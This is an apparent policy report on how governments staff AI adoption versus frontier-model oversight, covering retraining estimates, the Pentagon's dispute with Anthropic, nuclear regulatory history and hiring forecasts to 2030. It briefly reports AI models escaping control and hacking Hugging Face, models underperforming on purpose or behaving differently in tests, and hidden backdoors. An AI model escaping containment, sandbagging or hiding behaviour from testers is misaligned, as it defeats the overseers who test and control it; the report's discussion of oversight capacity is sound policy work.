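The estimates below are for people already competent in adoption work. They are rough judgements based on the task comparison and the advertisements, because none of the evidence above measures retraining time. They exclude the time needed for security clearance, which could take longer than the training.

| Current role | Retraining needed | Main gap |
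|---|---|---|
| Platform engineer | One to three months | Containing a model that may try to get out |
| Evaluation engineer | Three to six months, or up to a year without a security background | Threats, worst-case results and models that behave differently in tests |
| Procurement specialist | A few weeks for commercial work, two years or more for testing | Nearly all the technical work |
| Engineer who wants to become an alignment researcher | Two years or more | Research experience |
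| Manager | Three months to a year | Enough technical knowledge to challenge researchers |

Platform engineers can move into oversight most easily, because running many models reliably at once is much the same job whether the users are housing officers or testers. The evidence for this is fairly good, since AISI has infrastructure engineers in its cyber team and advertises for software engineers. They would mainly have to learn containment. A public service needs protection from outside attackers, but a test environment must also hold a capable model that may search for a way out, as OpenAI's models did before they hacked Hugging Face in July. An engineer who treated containment as an ordinary security setting could cause the kind of incident that AISI exists to prevent.

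Evaluation engineers know how to write test questions and spot unreliable scores, and some have used Inspect. They would need to learn how attackers think, how to keep pushing a model after it has failed, and how to recognise when it is underperforming on purpose. Those with a security background could probably run useful cyber tests within a few months, while biological tests would take longer or require a partner who knows the subject. The Institute for Progress expects that once CAISI has built its first set of tests, many will last for years without major updates, so a newcomer could begin by running existing tests under supervision and learn to design new ones later.

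Procurement specialists could be useful to an oversight body without becoming testers. It has to buy computing, hire outside experts and agree terms for access to unreleased models. Someone who has negotiated with AI suppliers knows how they try to limit what a customer can see, and would need only a few weeks to learn what testers require. But none of the AISI notices is for this work, so there may be very few posts. To test models themselves, most procurement specialists would have to learn programming, statistics and the basics of machine learning, so the estimate for them is at least two years.

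Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Adoption teams employ few of them. AISI demands hands-on research experience, which suggests that an adoption engineer would need a long time to become an alignment researcher, though someone who did a doctorate in machine learning before joining government might need only months. One possible route is a fellowship such as Astra, which aims to speed up careers in AI safety research and ease hiring bottlenecks. Wallich now manages its relaunch at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. An alignment researcher could help an adoption team test its AI agents almost immediately, but would be expensive to employ for routine service work.

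For managers, the most useful evidence is the AI Security Institute's job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Applicants need a record of delivering technical programmes with open-ended goals. They also need to know frontier AI well enough to recognise a good experiment and recommend stopping one that isn't working, though they don't have to be machine-learning researchers. A manager who has brought several AI tools into service may have the delivery record but not the knowledge of frontier AI. Someone who has worked closely with engineers might acquire that knowledge in three months, while someone who has mainly supervised contracts could need a year and might still find it hard to win the researchers' trust.

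## Does a government that uses AI widely oversee it better or worse?

Wide use of AI improves a government's oversight of frontier developers only if the government gains its own experts in the process and the officials who depend on the technology don't also decide whether it is safe. The United States currently meets neither condition well. Suppliers build many of its AI systems, and in 2026 the Pentagon's wishes as a customer shaped how the government treated Anthropic, one of the main frontier developers.

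How using AI affects a government's oversight of it depends on more than the skills of individual staff. An engineer who installs chatbots may never learn to test for catastrophic risks, but the engineer's department may still gain better tools, better-informed leaders and more influence over its suppliers. It may also become dependent on those suppliers.

### How adoption could strengthen oversight

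*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, makes the fullest argument for adoption. It first claims that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to be AI-related as public-sector ones. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving 10–30% for civilian agencies.

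Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. Agencies have too few technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and little reward for officials who try something new. Companies that use AI well gain money and experience, which make the next use easier. If AI progress accelerates, a constant delay also does more harm over time. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every year and the government always uses last year's models. When the best model scores 2, the government's scores 1. Three years later the scores are 16 and 8, so the difference has grown from 1 to 8. The ratio is still two to one, however, so it isn't obvious that the government's position is eight times worse.

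The argument about oversight is that developers may act too quickly for regulators to follow by hand. AI could, for instance, help NIST test new systems rapidly or let the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, monitor compliance automatically. A government without such tools might in practice leave AI companies to regulate themselves. It would also be easier for a supplier to influence, because it would have no experienced staff to judge rival products or run a system itself.

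Finally, Vaintrob argues that an agency that adopts AI slowly now may have to rush later, perhaps after an embarrassing cyberattack, when the systems are more dangerous and fewer companies sell them. Vaintrob suggests standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Since for-profit companies can't lend staff under that act, the teams would have to come mostly from universities, non-profits and other public bodies. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the website LessWrong pointed out that agencies would still need to approve and buy any tools prepared outside government, and train staff to use them.

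The claim that government is falling behind may now be less true of its use of AI than of its expertise. Brookings found that federal adoption has accelerated, but agencies have advertised fewer AI jobs and left much of the building to contractors. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, still found technical expertise in advanced AI concentrated in a handful of companies. Vaintrob's argument depends on expertise, because a government that relies on contractors for every system gets little practice in judging one.

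Which agencies adopt AI also matters. Vaintrob's priorities include NIST, CISA and the Bureau of Industry and Security, a much narrower programme than putting an assistant in every ministry. AISI and CAISI already use automated attackers to test models' safeguards, and they didn't need other departments to adopt AI first. Adoption elsewhere in government helps them less directly. For example, a minister who uses AI agents every day may take a warning about them more seriously.

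### Purchasing as leverage

A government can also influence developers through its contracts. Without passing a law, it could refuse to buy a model unless the developer reported serious incidents or let officials see its test results. This would be especially useful in the United States and Britain, where testing depends on developers' consent.

The US government has already changed its buying rules to block AI products that it considers ideologically biased, according to Mahmood. This shows that a large customer can make demands about how a model behaves, but those demands will reflect the priorities of the administration in power, which may not include catastrophic risk.

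One of Vaintrob's own replies to critics implies that this leverage is limited. Some critics worry that government contracts give AI companies more money to develop dangerous models sooner. In a discussion of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vaintrob answered that the effect is small, because private customers and investors provide most of the money. If so, a developer could also refuse a government's conditions and lose little income. If government contracts brought in 3% of a company's income and a condition would cost it 5% of the rest, the company would lose less by giving up the contracts.

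Contracts also cover only what the government buys. A developer could sell agencies a restricted model while using a more dangerous one internally, and the sale would give officials no right to inspect the second model unless the contract said so. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues that agencies need good information about what frontier developers will produce next. CAISI's testing agreements provide some of this information and don't depend on a purchase.

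### Objections, and the best replies to them

Dependence on suppliers is the most obvious danger. In the forum discussion, a critic, Michael, argued that officials who rely on AI will hesitate to restrict its development because doing so would make their own work harder. Michael cited Microsoft, whose Office software is so widespread in government that the company can get away with bad practices. Vaintrob replied that undue influence would be much worse in a government that had no experts of its own or bought from only one AI company.

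That is a good answer to dependence on a single company, but a less convincing one to dependence on AI as a whole, because a rule that slowed every frontier developer would affect all the government's suppliers at once.

Michael also doubted that incompetence is the main obstacle to good regulation. If governments are unwilling to regulate AI, giving officials better tools won't help, and may make them more attached to the technology. Vaintrob thinks governments need both willingness and competence, and that willingness is hard to predict. This reply has some force, since a disaster could make politicians willing to act within days, while a testing team takes years to build. However, it supports hiring testers more strongly than it supports buying chatbots.

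Officials may also be slow to find fault with a system they already use. An agency that has spent two years installing a system will face awkward questions if it then calls the system unsafe. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept using its fraud model despite evidence of bias against non-UK nationals. But the department's own analysts found that evidence, and the department published it. People who work with a system every day may notice faults that an outside inspector would miss. Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, so that a critical finding doesn't damage the career of the person who makes it.

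The problem may be worse in defence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military AI race is weakening long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as too unsafe for critical uses. Once an army has accepted a system, an overseer who calls it unsafe has to contradict another part of the state. Armed forces can reasonably argue that they sometimes have to accept risks a hospital wouldn't. That justifies a different risk threshold for military use, but it doesn't justify letting the military set the threshold for everyone.

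The movement of staff between agencies and suppliers is harder to deal with. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may go easy on it, perhaps without realising. Tech Force's partner companies, for example, promise to consider its recruits for jobs. But oversight bodies need some of this movement. AISI recruits from frontier developers because few other places teach the same skills, so a strict ban could harm testing more than it harmed the suppliers. Requiring officials to sell their shares, as AISI's chair did, removes one conflict but not the hope of a future job. A waiting period would address that hope but make government work less attractive.

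Finally, urgent work can take staff away from slower work. If a benefits office's AI assistant breaks, a minister will hear about it the same day, but few people will notice if a study of deceptive models starts three months late. A manager in charge of both will be tempted to move the researchers to fixing the assistant. The best protection is to give the testing team its own staff and budget, as Britain does with AISI, though this works only as long as senior leaders leave that budget alone.

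### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

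On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made 2 September the final deadline.

Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude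 by the department or its contractors was a national security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not acted by 20 November, so the September ruling still stood. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

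The dispute is a discouraging test of governments' leverage as buyers of AI. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its model, rather than to demand stronger safeguards, and Anthropic did not change its mind. The department then went beyond declining to buy and officially labelled the company a security risk.

The case also complicates the objection about dependence, because the Pentagon had built Claude into its systems and still acted against the supplier. Having other AI companies to buy from probably made this easier, as Vaintrob's reply would suggest. But the Pentagon was defending its own freedom to use the model, so the case is weak evidence that officials would confront a supplier whose model gave them everything they wanted and also helped people make bioweapons.

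A customer and an overseer may want opposite things from the same developer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This makes sense for a commander, because a supplier that can alter a model might restrict it during an operation. But when testers at AISI or CAISI find a way past a model's safeguards, they rely on the developer to alter the model.

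Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Anthropic is right, other developers may drop their own limits on military use. They may also become more careful about what they tell the government, which would harm voluntary testing, though that is a guess.

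The government also has a reasonable case, since many people would rather have elected leaders than a company decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Because the limits were Anthropic's own policy, the dispute doesn't show that the state would relax public safety rules to suit the Pentagon, though it does show how much depends on the administration in power. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws relying on a cooperative executive are brittle, and favours spreading oversight among independent bodies.

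### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for running the nuclear weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC held these jobs for 20 years. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that they were incompatible within a single agency. Both were historians at the regulator that replaced the AEC, so they may have had some reason to favour separating the jobs, but they also credit the AEC with imposing strict requirements against the industry's wishes.

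The conflict appeared as early as 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers said there was too little information to be sure it could run there safely. Before the AEC decided, its chairman revealed that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies resolved the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan.

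The congressional committee that supervised the AEC then asked its staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff recommended against this, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the advisers' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

The AEC did separate its regulators from the rest of its staff. In 1961 the regulators got their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 they moved to offices in a different town. But the same commissioners still set priorities for both sides. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so the caseload per person rose almost fivefold. The AEC also moved money from safety research on existing types of reactor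 to breeder reactors, despite objections from the regulators and the safety advisers.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a small simulated reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The result didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed greatly from a real reactor. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet and withheld information even from the congressional committee. At the time, the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme, and the agency was under pressure to license plants faster.

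This episode supports both sides of the argument about adoption. The AEC knew enough to find the problem because it ran its own reactors and laboratories, as Vaintrob would expect. It failed afterwards, when leaders with a programme to protect decided how to respond, which fits Michael's view that willingness matters more than competence. The episode also shows the weakness of separating staff within one agency, since the regulators had their own director and offices but could not stop the commissioners from moving the research money.

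### What the split did and did not fix

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to a fox guarding a henhouse. In October 1974, President Ford signed a law dividing it into two agencies, which opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration took 6,320 employees and the national laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took the other 1,970 employees, or 24% of the total. Besides safety, the split was motivated by a desire to license nuclear plants faster, which President Nixon had wanted a new agency to do after the Arab oil embargo of 1973.

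After the split, officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer overrule the regulators, but the regulators' habits changed much less. In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. One of the NRC's commissioners said it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license an individual plant without solving it.

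The Three Mile Island accident probably changed the NRC's practices more than the split had. The agency tightened the rules for training plant operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and opened an office to study malfunctions across the industry. Other plants had already had similar malfunctions, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported substantial changes. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the campaign group POGO, claimed that the agency had still left serious problems unresolved for years.

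*Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, an essay republished by Three Mile Island Alert, says that radiation from civilian reactors has not killed anyone in the NRC's 50 years. It is hard to say how much of this good record is due to the split, because serious accidents are rare and reactors have several layers of protection besides the regulator.

Separation has not shielded the NRC from political pressure either. A 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump pushed it to approve reactors faster. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues found gains in efficiency but warned that further changes could undermine the agency's independence and public confidence in it. The NRC lost more than 500 employees in 2025, including senior technical experts, according to Marlin's *The transformation of the NRC* (2026), which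 summarizes an American Nuclear Society article.

Aviation is a similar but less well-documented example. A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote air travel and to regulate its safety. Critics attacked this dual mandate after a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, and Congress changed it that October. A critic quoted in Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997) complained that the FAA had accepted airlines' claims about the cost of new flight recorders without sending its own investigators to check. Changing a regulator's mandate doesn't solve that problem unless the regulator also has investigators to send.

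### Where the comparison with AI fails

The AEC was trying to create an industry, while a tax office that uses AI is only a customer. A customer wants a product that works and can often switch suppliers, so it has less reason to protect any one company. The nuclear precedent therefore applies most directly to bodies that both promote and oversee AI, such as the EU AI Office and, to some extent, CAISI, and less to Britain, where AISI and i.AI are separate units. But governments may be becoming more like the AEC. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that by the end of the Biden administration, the US government had begun to see itself mainly as an enabler of the AI industry.

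The AEC could also refuse to license a reactor, and the NRC inherited that power. AISI and CAISI cannot block the release of a model, so keeping them away from adoption work would protect their judgement without giving them any way to enforce it. That separation might even reduce their influence, if ministers pay more attention to a unit that also helps them deliver public services.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in that the companies know more than the government does. The government controlled nuclear technology before private companies entered the field, and it had its own laboratories to check their claims. An AI regulator would struggle to understand the models without close contact with developers, but that contact would make it more likely to adopt their views. It also has less time to decide how close to be. The Atomic Energy Commission took about a year to process a construction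 permit in 1965, while frontier developers now release important models every few months.

AISI has built a large technical team without offering recruits the chance to build public services. The old worry among Congress's advisers that good engineers wouldn't take purely regulatory jobs therefore looks weaker for AI, at least on a small scale. An AI regulator as large as the NRC was in 1975, with nearly 2,000 employees, might find recruiting much harder.

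## Which way is the balance likely to move?

Between now and 2030, governments will almost certainly hire more people to use AI than to oversee frontier developers. Oversight could still grow faster in percentage terms, because it starts with so few people. It could also have all the staff it needs while remaining a small share of government AI staff.

### Why the two demands grow differently

Demand for adoption staff rises with the number of places where a government uses AI. Each agency, hospital or military unit has its own data, rules and old software, and someone has to fit the model to them. American recruitment is starting to follow this pattern. OPM launched a hiring drive for NASA in March 2026, as FedScoop reported, and opened War Force for the Pentagon in June. In November Kupor announced plans for more branches of this kind (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech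 Force tracks*). Contractors and shared platforms slow the growth in government staff but are unlikely to stop it.

Demand for oversight staff depends on how many frontier developers there are, how often they release important models, how thoroughly the government tests each one and what the law requires.

Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and a government testing centre checks every model for three kinds of risk. If each check takes one person 55 working days, the checks take 5 × 4 × 3 × 55 = 3,300 days a year, or 15 people working 220 days each. Another 15 people build new tests, so the centre needs 30 people. The same government has 400 adoption specialists, ten at each of 40 agencies.

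| Change | Oversight staff needed | Adoption staff | Oversight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 400 | 7% |
| Twice as many agencies use AI | 30 | 800 | 4% |
| Twice as many developers | 45 | 400 | 10% |
| Twice as many developers, and each check takes twice as long | 75 | 400 | 16% |

When the number of agencies doubles, oversight's share of the government's AI specialists falls by almost half, but each model gets the same scrutiny as before. In the last row, a centre that still had 30 people would be 45 short, even though its share would still be 7%. Neither a small share nor a stable one therefore shows whether oversight has enough staff.

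Demand for oversight staff could rise steeply. The Institute for Progress expects AI to keep improving in biology, robotics and AI research itself, and each of these may need new tests. It also considers testing for hidden backdoors an open research problem that many more people could usefully work on. New laws also create jobs that don't involve testing models, such as the EU's planned enforcement posts. The duties these laws create tend to begin all at once, when a law takes effect, while AI adoption spreads from office to office.

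### Tech Force and CAISI compared

The table compares the number of people in Tech Force with the number CAISI could afford under the Institute for Progress's cost model.

| Scenario | Tech Force staff | Implied CAISI staff | Tech Force staff per CAISI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 500 | 22 | 23 |
| Tech Force meets its goal, CAISI's budget stays at $10 million | 1,000 | 22 | 45 |
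| Tech Force meets its goal, CAISI gets the $20 million in the House bill | 1,000 | 44 | 23 |
| Tech Force meets its goal, Congress funds the 2027 request | 1,000 | 59 | 17 |
| Tech Force meets its goal, CAISI gets the full $84 million | 1,000 | 185 | 5 |

The House bill would double CAISI's budget, but the ratio would stay the same because Tech Force would double too. Only the last scenario would change the ratio greatly.

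These ratios do not measure all adoption and oversight work. They count Tech Force but leave out people whom agencies recruit directly or through older fellowships. Many Tech Force members, however, are general engineers who may never work on an AI system. If 40% of the current 500 work on AI, the ratio falls from 23 to 9. The oversight count includes CAISI, which also does some adoption work, and omits the NSA's testers.

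The gap looks wider when measured by hires instead of staff. To keep 1,000 people in two-year jobs, Tech Force must hire 500 a year. If CAISI had 59 people and lost 15% of them annually, it would hire about nine a year to replace them. Tech Force would have about 17 times as many staff as CAISI, but would hire about 56 times as many people each year. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for people finishing Tech Force to stay in government. If 30% did, about 150 of the 500 who finish each year would stay. In two years, adoption teams could gain more permanent staff than CAISI would have in total under the full cost model.

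Congress has not yet settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). The House bill would authorise a flat $20 million a year until 2032. At 3% annual inflation, the 2032 amount would be worth about $17 million in 2027 money, enough to fund 38 people instead of 44.

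Money may not be the only limit on CAISI's hiring. The bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supports authorising more than $20 million, so the final version could provide more money.

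### What did the shocks of 2026 change?

The United States had both a frightening model and a serious accident in 2026, and so far they have led to new committees and new duties for existing agencies. There is little sign of new testing posts, though such events might be expected to help oversight bodies recruit.

Claude Mythos Preview came first, in April. The White House quickly set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Both steps relied on people who already had other jobs. That was sensible in the first week, when nobody could have recruited a testing team in time, but it meant the government had no more testers for the next model than it had for this one.

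The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was a better opportunity to add staff. Its only clause about hiring required OPM to expand Tech Force's recruitment of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to measure models' hacking abilities but created no posts for that work, and it made everything subject to the money Congress provides.

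The order also increased demand for adoption. It told CISA to expand programmes that use AI for cyber defence and to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This is a reasonable response to a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use it to find them before attackers do. But it means a dangerous model can create more work for the people who install AI than for those who test it.

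The administration responded similarly to the agent incidents later in the year. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, including the July attack on Hugging Face, Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary promise can improve a company's behaviour, but it doesn't require inspectors as a legal duty does.

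In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its four leaders all have other jobs, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Two of them oversee large adoption programmes. Kupor's agency runs Tech Force, and the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, took charge of the CDAO in 2025. None of the four comes from CAISI, though the group could still ask Congress for more testers.

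CAISI itself lost several people during these months, and Reuters reported the plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In October the company Scale, in partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Partnerships like this let CAISI obtain a test without employing everyone needed to build it. Borrowed officials can also fill gaps, but the Institute for Progress calls such measures piecemeal and doubts they could support even a limited version of the centre.

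Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, argues that any collective response to AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise. CAISI's experience supports this, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But budgets change slowly. The 2027 request predates Mythos, so the administration's fiscal 2028 request will be the first full budget proposal since the year's events.

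Britain added money faster, but the £120 million for AISI in its October package was about half of what went into AI systems for defending the country.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security may grow much faster than CAISI. A Senate bill would provide the bureau with $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* lists $235 million for fiscal 2026. The increase of $179 million is 11 times the one NIST requested for CAISI. Most of it will probably pay for export controls on many technologies rather than frontier oversight. But if the bureau spent a tenth of the increase on monitoring frontier developers, it could afford about 40 people at the cost model's rate, nearly twice CAISI's implied staff.

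### How far can AI agents replace staff?

AI agents will probably reduce the number of engineers needed for each project, in both adoption and oversight. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in some of AISI's simulated network attacks, and an agent that can find its way through an unfamiliar network can probably do much of the work of connecting an assistant to a council's housing records. But Mythos Preview failed in most of its attempts, so someone would have to check the agent's work.

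However, approvals and official decisions, rather than engineering, often delay adoption projects. When the Pentagon added data to Advana, security checks could take months. An AI agent might prepare the paperwork in an afternoon, but an official would still have to accept the risk of connecting the system. Someone must also decide whether a benefits office needs the tool at all, and answer for it when a claimant complains.

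Testers already automate much of their work, including attacks on models' safeguards. Checking the results is harder to automate, because someone has to read the model's long written reasoning to learn why it succeeded or failed. Another model could do the first reading, but it might miss the same things as the model under test, especially if the same company made both.

Automating tests can even create more work for people. Suppose a 55-day check consists of 40 days building and running the test and 15 days studying the results. If agents do 90% of the building and running, the check takes a person only 19 days. But the testers may then try four times as many set-ups, because each takes so little work to run. Studying the results would take 60 days, for a total of 64. If agents also halved the time spent studying results, the total would be 34 days. That would save 21 days, compared with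 the 36 saved if the number of set-ups had stayed the same and agents had helped only with building and running.

CAISI might also need fewer people once it has built its first tests, if those tests last for years, as the Institute for Progress expects. That may be too optimistic for cyber tests, since AISI's expert-level tasks went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year. Once most new models pass a test, it can't be used to tell which of them is more dangerous, so someone has to build a harder one.

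Agents cannot take over the part of the job that requires authority. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agents could run every benchmark behind that decision, but a developer that disagreed would want to argue with a person, and Congress would want a person to question.

AI agents will probably save more labour in adoption than in testing, because judgement makes up more of a tester's work than of an adoption engineer's. That would narrow the gap between the two workforces if the number of projects stayed the same, but the number will probably grow, because agencies that could never afford an engineering team will be able to start AI projects.

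### A forecast to 2030

There is roughly a 97% chance that, from 2027 to 2030, the governments of the United States, Britain and the EU (including its member states) will together hire more AI specialists to adopt AI than to oversee frontier developers.

The American figures suggest that adoption will recruit more AI staff than oversight, even under assumptions that favour oversight. Suppose CAISI grows from 22 people to 185 by the end of 2030 and loses 15% of its staff each year. It would need 163 hires to grow and about 60 to replace those who leave, or roughly 225 in all. If Tech Force recruits 500 people a year, it will hire 2,000 over the same period. If one in eight of them worked on AI, Tech Force alone would hire more AI staff than CAISI.

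In Britain, the extra £120 million could raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If its technical staff grew in proportion, it would gain about 67 people. At the pace of recent years, the civil service would add about 10,000 digital staff by March 2030, well short of its target. If one in 140 of those new staff specialised in using AI, hiring for adoption would still exceed AISI's gain in technical staff.

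CAISI's growth is much less certain. It has perhaps a 65% chance of at least doubling its implied staff by 2030, because the administration asked for more than a doubling before Mythos and members of both parties support a larger centre. The chance that it reaches 185 staff is perhaps 15%. Its budget did not clearly increase in a year with two major shocks, and a new president could reorganise it in 2029, as Trump did in 2025.

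The main forecast could be wrong for several reasons:

- **Licensing.** Congress could require government approval for every frontier model and station inspectors at developers' offices. An agency the size of the early Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with nearly 2,000 employees, could rival adoption hiring in the United States. The June order explicitly avoids mandatory licensing, so this would probably take a disaster or a change of government.
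- **A collapse in adoption hiring.** Agencies could leave almost all the work to contractors and AI agents. Government use of AI would keep growing, but the specialists would be on other payrolls. Adoption hiring would have to fall extremely far for oversight to overtake it without a licensing agency.
- **Secret hiring.** The NSA and its foreign counterparts could recruit hundreds of people to test frontier models without publishing the number. The forecast would then be wrong, or closer to wrong, without outsiders knowing.
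- **A broader definition of oversight.** A count that included everyone who defends government networks against AI-assisted attacks would move many Tech Force recruits from adoption to oversight, though none of them would have examined a frontier developer's model.
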